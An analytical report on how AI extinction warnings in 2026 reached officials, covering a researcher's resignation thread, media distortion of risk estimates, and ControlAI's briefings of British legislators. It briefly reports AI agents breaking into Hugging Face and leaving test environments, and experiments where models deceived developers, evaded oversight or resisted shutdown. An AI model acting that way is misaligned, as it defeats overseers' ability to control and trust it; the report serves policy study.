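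On 10 September, Trump said he was not worried about extinction. He also mentioned Xi's coming visit, but Sanger and Volz noted that he talked about the state dinner rather than an agreement on AI. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports two earlier reactions to the warning. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop", while Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the government's AI testing centre, wrote that recent progress led him to see a meaningful risk.

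By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed on X within hours, and Elon Musk, who runs a competing laboratory, replied "Dario is right". On 13 September, Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the same day that an emergency session to regulate AI would make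 America lose the race with China.

Trump responded on 14 September, writing on his own network, Truth Social, that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the country already had one (quoted in The Straits Times). Schumer requested his classified briefing the same day. Within a week, the resignation thread had led the president, the Speaker and the heads of the leading AI companies to take public positions. The thread probably did not prompt the talks between Bessent and He Lifeng on 20 September, since sources had told Reuters early in the month that officials were preparing talks on AI.

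The thread did not persuade everyone who saw it. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker accepted that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, but thought it would be a waste for their own staff to study the subject at length and preferred to leave that to a select committee.

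This disagreement seems only partly informed. The lawmaker knew of the warning but said they rejected it because the prediction was extreme, which has little to do with whether it is true. People who have not studied the evidence have to judge a warning by how credible the person giving it seems, and someone who opens with human extinction seems less credible. Researchers who want to reach this lawmaker might do better to start with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

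### What was new in September

Most of what alarmed Congress had been public for years. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support ways of slowing the automation of AI development. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

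Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, had heard a higher estimate than Hubinger's a year earlier. He told the television programme *The View* on 9 September that he had asked Musk on his own podcast how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and that Musk's answer of 10 to 20% had shocked him. Cruz and Sanders have each been working on AI legislation, but neither Musk's estimate nor the 2023 statement had drawn a reaction like this week's.

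The posts did add information about the companies. Hubinger is responsible for the research he was describing, so his remark that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence carries more weight than the same remark from an outsider. Coxon said that executives expressed fears in private which they played down in the press. Outsiders cannot check that, but an internal chat at Anthropic gives it some support. One employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", and another approved, according to a New York Times report relayed by Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* (2026).

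All of this is evidence of what developers believe. Coxon disclosed no new test results or incidents. A negotiator who read the whole thread would have learned how frightened some well-placed people were, but not how often agents leave their test environments or how anyone could verify a limit on them.

Amodei's essay was more useful to governments. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, but he now considered the situation totally different. According to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators permanent access comparable to that of its employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Officials who want outside checks on AI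 can hold both companies to these promises.

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* is about Hubinger's estimate, but it mentions lower down that Anthropic had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AISI. The British government told CBS that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. For a British official preparing for talks, the lack of access to Anthropic's newest model matters more than the headline, but it is harder to convey in a social media post.

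### How one estimate changed as people relayed it

Hubinger's estimate is a good test of the channel because his original words are public. He personally estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years. In a follow-up post, he said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduces both posts in English.

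Ali relayed the number and the period correctly but left out the follow-up, which Hubinger may not have written yet. CBS News also got the number right. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), a story on a San Francisco news site, dropped "more than" from the headline but kept the point about present models. The CNN story that Scripps News carried on 9 September wrongly put the chance at "under 10%", perhaps because somebody misread the ">" sign. It got the caveat right because Anthropic pointed CNN to Hubinger's follow-up when asked for comment.

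The date also changed. Coxon had written about the end of the decade, Marks about the next few years and Hubinger about the next ten years. VandeHei and Allen quoted all three men accurately, but their opening sentence said all three had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), which cites Axios, gave all three men the same deadline. Chen's headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), then combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, who had given no number in the thread. Below the headline, Chen reported Hubinger's estimate correctly.

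| Version | Chance | Time limit | Who is said to have made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's own post | Above 10% | Within the next decade | Hubinger |
| Ali | Above 10% | Within the next decade | Hubinger |
| CBS News | More than 10% | Within the next decade | Hubinger |
| Maxwell (headline) | 10% | Within 10 years | An Anthropic researcher |
| Scripps News | Under 10% | Over the next decade | Hubinger |
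| VandeHei and Allen (opening) | None given | This decade | Three Anthropic researchers |
| Raw Story (opening) | None given | Before the decade is over | Three Anthropic researchers |
| Chen (headline) | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon |

Moving the deadline from ten years to 2030 may look like a detail, but it changes the estimate a good deal. Suppose that the risk is the same every year. If the chance of extinction over ten years is *p*, the chance over *t* years is

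1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/10).

With *p* at 10% and about 4.3 years between September 2026 and the end of 2030, the risk for that period is 4.4%, so Chen's headline more than doubles it. Hubinger might not assume a constant risk, since he is worried about a particular development that could come early or late. But nobody who relayed the number asked him how he would spread the risk over time.

Amodei's essay went through similar changes. He had written that he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) quotes the sentence with its hedges but drops them from its headline. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the attack on Hugging Face as an incident in "a joint project" between that company and OpenAI. This would be the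 most damaging of these errors for someone preparing rules on incident reports, because it presents the victim as a partner.

Anyone could have caught these mistakes within minutes by opening the originals.

### Vance, Ansari and Biden

A few officials have named the specialist work they read. In a May 2025 podcast interview, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. *AI 2027*, published that April, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and the United States and China race each other towards superintelligence. Douthat had recently interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write it, but Vance said he had not listened to that episode. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might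 not pause as well.

By his own account, the US vice president had read a long specialist scenario within about two months of its release. His answer about China also addressed the scenario's central problem. The interview does not show that he accepted the forecast or that it changed the administration's actions. Three months earlier he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and he did not withdraw that remark in the interview. The forecast dates have since changed more than once, so a reader who stopped in 2025 would have outdated ones.

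On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, reposted the essay. According to VOA, she asked how many more such warnings Congress needed, called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

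Her post shows that a member of Congress, or an aide who runs her account, saw the essay soon after it came out and thought it useful. She went further than Wang, who asked researchers to depart from the "default path" but did not mention a ban in the passages VOA quotes. She may well have held her position before she read him. A warning from an executive at a company that builds frontier AI is useful to a legislator who already wants to restrict such companies, and the repost doesn't show whether she also learned anything from it.

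The story about President Biden is older and comes from one witness. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, an AI system escapes control and sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

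Reed had a reason to tell a good anecdote, since he was speaking as Biden signed his executive order on AI. In the same account, he said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. The film came out in July 2023, but Biden had told reporters in April that AI could be dangerous, and in May he had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies. So the film cannot have started his concern, though it may have sharpened it, and Reed claimed no more than that.

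Films have had more effect in other cases. Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016), describes how Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a teenager could break into military computers. The general was in a position to check, and a week later he reported that the problem was much worse than that. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year.

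### What officials read

Good figures on where officials learn about AI are scarce, and the closest studies are about other subjects. Paul Avey and Michael Desch (2014) surveyed people who had held senior U.S. national-security posts. Many followed academic research but doubted the value of its most technical methods, which suggests a demand for people who can explain research in plain language. In 2014 the Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, surveyed staff about social media. Most said that 30 or fewer similar comments on a post were enough to get their office's attention. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither shows which AI newsletters or podcasts aides follow today.

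Cruz said he had read Coxon's "whole tweet thread", and Vance said he had read the paper. By their own accounts, neither needed an intermediary, so the two-step flow does not describe every official. Both men, however, deal with technology more than most officials do. Staff write many of the posts that appear under a legislator's name, so a post is better evidence of what an office knows than of what its member has read.

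Solender's "dozens" of lawmakers are also a minority of the 535 voting members of Congress. If "dozens" means 24 to 99, between 4% and 19% of members called for action that week. The others may have missed the thread, disagreed with it or seen no advantage in commenting.

View counts are the most quoted figures about Coxon's thread, but the least helpful for judging whether officials saw it. The thread had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times, and Business Today later put the figure at more than 165 million. Some reporters treated views as people: ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, so a person who sees a post on a phone and again on a laptop is counted twice. A worldwide total also cannot show whether anyone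 at the Treasury or in Beijing saw the thread.

Researchers could measure this fairly easily by asking a defined list of aides and negotiators to name the last three things they read or heard about AI and where each came from. Aides will remember that more accurately than how much time they spend on X.

### Speed, party and private interests

The main advantage of the channel is speed. Hubinger's statement that his company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence was on Axios by the following morning. He also needed no government clearance to make it, which was useful when the US testing centre had gone quiet and the White House was keeping its evaluation framework secret. Serving employees are not entirely free to speak, however. Marks said that he was writing in a personal capacity, and Anthropic used Hubinger's follow-up as its answer to CNN.

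Claims that people can repeat without explanation spread faster. The Hugging Face attack and the letter from more than 1,300 AI workers had been public since July, but many lawmakers in Washington started paying attention when Coxon wrote that AI could kill them. The earlier news may have prepared them to react. An official who learned about AI this way in September knows the worst case but very little about how systems have failed so far. Two weeks after Coxon's thread, Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI would not "kill us all". He was rejecting nearly the same words that Coxon had used, but the phrase is too common to prove that he took it from the thread.

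People's party affiliation influenced what they heard next. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News that Coxon's warnings were part of a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting regulation. A Republican aide who relied on Fox would have heard about the thread along with a reason to ignore it. Democrats used the thread to attack Republicans for inaction, and several spoke of AI as something to deal with in 2027 if they won a majority. But reactions did not always follow party lines. Luna and Cruz are conservative Republicans, and the anonymous Democrat thought Coxon was wrong.

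Almost everyone in the argument had money or a cause at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was preparing to go public and was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. He granted that the concern might be genuine but still objected to letting the industry police itself. On the other side, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the AI labs, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research that is popular with people in AI policy.

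Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer benefited from making the company sound powerful. This answers the charge of marketing in his case, but it does not make his predicted dates more reliable, because he could be sincere and still be wrong.

Specialist writers have commitments too, but the better ones state them and examine the argument in detail. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. Eli Lifland (2026) replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He co-wrote *AI 2027* and wants governments to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown.

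Lifland noticed that Amodei hardly mentioned international coordination, and inferred that Amodei thought a domestic slowdown might be enough. Lifland disagreed. He thought that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China was much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down for long enough without an international deal. Another expert might think the safety problem is easier or the lead is longer, and Amodei might say that Lifland misread him.

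A reply like this is more useful to Bessent's staff than the thread that drew 165 million views. The case for an agreement with Beijing depends on how much time safety work needs and how long the American lead is. The reply identifies both questions, and an aide can ask people with better evidence than Lifland about them.

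## Briefings of legislators by campaign groups, and whether they change anything

Campaign groups ask officials for a meeting, explain the dangers of advanced AI in person and then ask for something in return. The best-documented example is ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed more than a hundred British legislators, and more than a hundred have signed its statement. It is harder to tell whether the briefings changed what those legislators think or do, though experiments with other officials on other subjects provide a little evidence.

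### How ControlAI briefs a legislator

García Martínez, who leads the British campaign, described its first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She extended the account to February 2026 in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The later sample includes the earlier one.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
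| Period | Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | September 2024 to February 2026 |
| First briefings | Over 70 legislators, plus 8 meetings with staff only | 126 with legislators, 14 with staff only |
| Members of the House of Commons (MPs) | Just over a third | 42% |
| Members of the House of Lords (peers) | About the same | 35% |
| Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | Just under a third | 22% |
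| Signed the statement | 1 in 3 of those briefed | Over 100 in total |

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez first looked for legislators with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to people she had no connection with. If they did not answer, she wrote again, often several times. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleague might also be interested. A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend.

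She avoids opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the listener will ask how, and she does not think an advocate has the standing to make that case alone. Instead, she shows them the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, who include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. To explain what worries the signatories, she says that engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from data, and its developers cannot tell from the finished model why it does what it does. ControlAI describes such models as "grown, not built". She then discusses agents, and experiments by the testing group Apollo Research in which some models deceived their developers or tried to evade oversight to reach a goal they had been given. She closes by arguing that companies should have to show that AI is safe before anyone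 uses it, as they must for bridges, medicines and aircraft.

She then asks the legislator to sign the campaign statement. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It also calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. In 2025 García Martínez wrote on the forum LessWrong, where she posted the first account as leticiagarcia (2025), that the group wanted a regulator and a licensing system, including a licence for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By early 2026 the group was arguing for an outright ban.

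### What the legislators knew and how they objected

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the legislators she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a speech. She does not mention a questionnaire, so the figure is an impression. Their aides knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff.

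The mistakes she describes are better evidence than the percentage. Legislators were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. Some people assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. One legislator trusted a company's board to stop any project too dangerous to continue, and an aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Anyone who believes that an engineer programs each behaviour is likely to treat an attack like the one on Hugging Face as misuse.

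An American advocate whom García Martínez quotes found similar gaps in Congress. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were surprised that whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The director of one district office asked for materials to help explain what a data centre is. These observations, like most of the British ones, are from well before the incidents of summer 2026, so legislators may know more now.

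Legislators are polite, so García Martínez judges whether an argument has worked by what they do. Many read down the list of signatories with visible surprise. When she brought press articles, they often asked to keep them. She advises advocates to leave out technical detail, because a politician who cannot repeat an argument will not defend it in public. That is sound advice for a campaign, but legislators learn more about who is worried than about how AI systems fail, as with Coxon's thread.

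Some legislators objected that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that employees have given up valuable shares to do the same. Others were defeatist and asked how a government that could not remove videos of suicides from the internet would manage something as powerful as advanced AI. She replies that this is the reason to act before companies release the technology. One legislator stopped her halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", so she now brings up possible next steps earlier.

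### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis worked out the idea in *Convention* (1969). It matters wherever speaking alone is risky. Suppose 60 MPs privately fear losing control of AI, and each expects to be laughed at for mentioning it. If another private briefing persuades one more MP, that MP will stay silent too. If all of them sign a public list, each learns what the others think, and the subject becomes safer to raise.

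The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on the first few people. Suppose that among 100 legislators, one will sign unprompted, another will sign once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the legislator who needed one colleague needs two instead, only the first person signs, although 99 of the 100 are as willing as before.

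García Martínez describes a similar pattern. MPs and aides who saw a draft of the statement told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, and the next thirty or forty came steadily. After that, she writes, supporters introduced their colleagues, constituents wrote in, and the message spread "faster and faster".

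The number of signatures does not show this acceleration. ControlAI began systematic briefings in November 2024 and announced its hundredth supporter around December 2025, a rate of nearly eight a month. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, according to a comparison of campaigns by lgonza and a co-author, so the rate had fallen to about five a month. The MP Alex Sobel still put the figure at "over 125" after Andy Burnham's new government took office. The campaign may have been running out of legislators who were easy to persuade. García Martínez could still point to other kinds of growth, such as the two debates on superintelligence that peers held in January 2026.

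### From signatures to a bill

Some of this activity clearly involved ControlAI. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the group for its support as he opened a debate on an international moratorium, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), which reproduces the official record. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records an MP thanking two people from another campaign, PauseAI, for help in preparing a debate on AI safety.

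In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs backed it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the government did not endorse the plan. Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists among its supporters, later proposed a similar power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

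The largest result so far is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote and Sobel introduced on 8 September. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, impose controls on its "precursors", set criminal penalties that could include prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

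The bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, so a court would not need to measure intelligence. As quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers AI that can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned. But the ban might cover a hacking tool that could do nothing except disable a police network. A developer also may not know whether a model has such an ability until after training it, which is presumably why the bill controls precursors.

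Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that the bill was not the right approach. However, ministers were exploring narrower measures on national-security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill's second reading was set for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this one little chance without government backing.

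ControlAI also works in Canada, where one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. lgonza and their co-author write that these meetings resulted in several parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence. They do not show how the meetings led to the hearings, and a committee might have taken up AI anyway. Hearings have an advantage over private briefings because opponents can attend and the evidence goes on the record.

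The British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade reached some of the same conclusions through its own hearings. After questioning developers and former employees, it called for an AI safety law and a regulator that could pause dangerous training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also wanted companies to report incidents and near misses, but it did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. A government looking for a position to take to the G20 will find the committee's report more useful than Sobel's bill.

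### A comparison by allies

lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. The comparison is not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

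Their main evidence is that about three full-time advisers gathered 125 signatures in 16 months, on a subject few politicians had heard of. The total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster. The other 93 are split almost equally between MPs and peers. The campaign looks less exceptional when only MPs are counted. The yearly rates below are calculated from the figures in the comparison.

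| Campaign | Signatories | Period | All signatories per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

Even 94 signatories a year may be too high. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would lengthen the period from 16 months to about 20 and lower the rate to 75 a year. In the same comparison, ControlAI signed up 8.9% of all parliamentarians, while 6.8% of local councillors signed a pledge for the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. The 8.9% seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories, including devolved legislators, by the membership of the two Westminster chambers alone. Without the devolved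 legislators, it would be about 6.6%.

ControlAI still did well for its size. Friends of the Earth had more than a hundred staff and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and it asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which is a small commitment. The People's Pledge had rich and well-connected leaders and a friendly press. But Friends of the Earth's campaign, the Big Ask, ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum. ControlAI has not yet achieved anything similar. The comparison also concludes that giving the group more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Recruitment speed cannot support that conclusion without an estimate of how much each signature lowers the risk.

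One reader of leticiagarcia's first account argued that if a small group could sway legislators so easily by frightening them, lobbyists with something pleasant to offer could sway more of them, and further. Another replied that this would be true only if politicians were impressed by whoever reached them first. Nobody has checked with the signatories a year later to see which reader was right.

### Who accepts a meeting, and what a signature means

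The effect of a briefing is the difference between the share of legislators who sign after being briefed and the share of similar legislators who would sign if asked without a briefing. ControlAI reports only the first share, which was a third in 2025 and about 48.5% by May 2026.

The 48.5% figure excludes everyone who signed by email or before their meeting started. If it applies to the roughly 160 meetings ControlAI had held by then, about 78 signatures followed a briefing, and the other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, came from people who had not yet heard one.

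Legislators who give a stranger 45 minutes to discuss AI are also likely to be more worried about it than their colleagues already. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a peer urges the government to recognise an extinction threat and champion a ban, which is almost exactly ControlAI's position. The peer also mentions a lifelong interest in the subject and says they first spoke about it in the Lords in their twenties. ControlAI did not inform such people of the risk, though it may have helped them to organise.

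A signature is also poor evidence of understanding. The statement's opening sentence reports what scientists and company heads have said, so a legislator who doubts them can sign it honestly. Many MPs would support binding rules on powerful AI because of deepfakes or jobs. García Martínez acknowledges that visible harms such as sexualised deepfakes made some legislators want to know more. The letter to Burnham also came in the same week as Coxon's resignation thread. ControlAI could separate its own effect from these events by randomly choosing which legislators to invite first, then asking both groups the same few factual questions before briefing the second.

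### Field experiments on informing officials

The clearest result from experiments of this kind on other subjects comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw them. In another, the researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a short session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to raise tax revenue. More than a year later, learning about the research had raised the probability that a city was sending the letters by 10 percentage points, from roughly 30 percent.

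So one short meeting can change what a government does, but it changed nothing in most cities, even though the policy was simple, inexpensive and backed by good evidence.

For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer randomly assigned which members of an American state legislature were briefed on which bills. Briefed members became more likely to cosponsor the bill, publicly adding their names to it. Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) found that legislators who shared an office with a briefed member also became more likely to cosponsor. This is the best experimental support for ControlAI's belief that positions spread from one legislator to the next.

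Zelizer got a different result in four later experiments with Matthew Camp and Michael Schwam-Baird, in which advocates lobbied randomly chosen members of two state legislatures. *The Limits of Lobbying: Null Effects from Four Field Experiments in Two State Legislatures* reports that the lobbying had no detectable effect. The source of the information might explain the difference, since legislators have reason to discount what an advocate tells them, but the experiments did not isolate this. ControlAI is an advocate, so its briefings are probably closer to the lobbying in these later experiments.

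Pressure from voters can also work. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) had constituents telephone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, which raised the chance of a supportive vote by about 12 percentage points. The callers mainly told legislators what voters wanted and taught them little about bullying. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and their co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to these emails.

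In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville questioned people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, including policymakers, development staff and researchers. Participants guessed how well a programme worked, saw the results of a study and guessed again. They revised their guesses more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

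A small calculation shows why precision matters. If *s* is the uncertainty in an official's present estimate and *e* the uncertainty in a new result, both as standard deviations, the new result should get the weight

*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

Suppose an official thinks that a model breaks its limits in 10% of tests, give or take 5 points, and a tester then reports 30%. If the tester's figure is also accurate to within 5 points, the official should give it a weight of one half and raise the estimate to 20%. If the figure comes from a few runs and is accurate only to within 15 points, its weight falls to one tenth and the estimate should rise only to 12%. Vivalt and Coville's participants tended to give precise and imprecise results weights that were too similar. An official who did the same would react too strongly to a weak test, whether its result was alarming or reassuring.

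Even governments that produce good evidence often leave it unused. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run to improve their letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, and stronger evidence made little difference. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. Staff could add the improvement to a letter they already sent, but someone had to take responsibility for a new one.

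### The deficit model

García Martínez quotes the American advocate's prediction that most politicians will never understand the danger unless someone goes to Washington to explain it. Scholars of science communication would recognise this as the deficit model, the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack facts and will agree once they have them. Critics of the model coined the name in the 1980s, when British scientists worried that an ignorant public would turn against science.

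The sociologist Brian Wynne gave the classic counterexample. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the British government restricted sheep sales in Cumbria because of radioactive fallout and told farmers that the restrictions would last about three weeks, but they lasted for years. The farmers stopped believing the scientists because the scientists had been wrong and had ignored what farmers knew about their own hills and flocks, so a better leaflet on radiation would not have restored their trust.

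Knowledge can even widen a disagreement. In a survey of about 1,500 Americans, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that people who understood science and numbers better were no more worried about climate change on average. They were more divided, and their views were closer to those typical of their own cultural group. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to read simple tables about public and private services. The politicians misread figures that went against their politics, and giving them more evidence made this worse.

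Facts can still matter. The Brazilian mayors learned a fact they had not known, and some of them acted on it. That fact concerned reminder letters, a subject on which few people's political identity depends. Facts probably matter most before people have taken sides on a subject. By García Martínez's account, AI was still at that stage in the British Parliament, where a legislator's background affected a meeting more than party did. In Washington, the reaction to Coxon's thread suggests that sides are already forming.

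ControlAI uses facts to persuade legislators, but it also uses polls, constituents' emails and the example of their colleagues. García Martínez found that a legislator can be well informed and still not know what to do.

The British government is the hardest case for the deficit model to explain. It has one of the world's best testing institutes, and ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office. In early 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Yet ministers oppose the ban. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a minister answers peers by citing the institute's tests and the "considerable debate" about when superintelligence might arrive. In an exchange on Westminster Brief, another minister questioned whether superintelligence was achievable at all. According to another page there, a minister answered an MP's call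 for enforceable international standards by pointing to existing rules that apply where people use AI.

Some of these replies may be a polite way of avoiding the question. But they come from a government that has heard the warning and is unsure of the forecast, prefers another policy, or does not want to discourage investment. Repeating the warning would not change any of this, though evidence on how long superintelligence will take might resolve the uncertainty about the forecast.

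### From mayors to negotiators

The Brazilian result is weak evidence about whether a briefing would lead Bessent or He Lifeng to support a limit on AI development. A mayor who hears about reminder letters can order them immediately, and they will bring in money whatever the neighbouring town does. A negotiator acts on instructions and needs the other government to agree. The evidence on AI risk is also of a different kind, since nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe.

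It applies better to small steps that one government can take alone. After Australia's nine-day delay, an official could require staff to check the inbox for security reports more than once a day, or to send the AI safety institute a copy of any report involving an agent. These steps are about as cheap as a letter to taxpayers. The evidence from the American cities suggests adding them to existing procedures, such as a cyber agency's form for rating incidents.

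The experiments with legislators apply less well to negotiators. A legislator can cosponsor a bill alone, but a diplomat cannot sign a campaign statement, and other departments must clear a position before it becomes the government's. Campaigners also meet few of the people who negotiate. lgonza and their co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They note that ministers have good reasons to meet companies. Still, a British negotiator is much more likely to have heard industry's account from a minister than ControlAI's.

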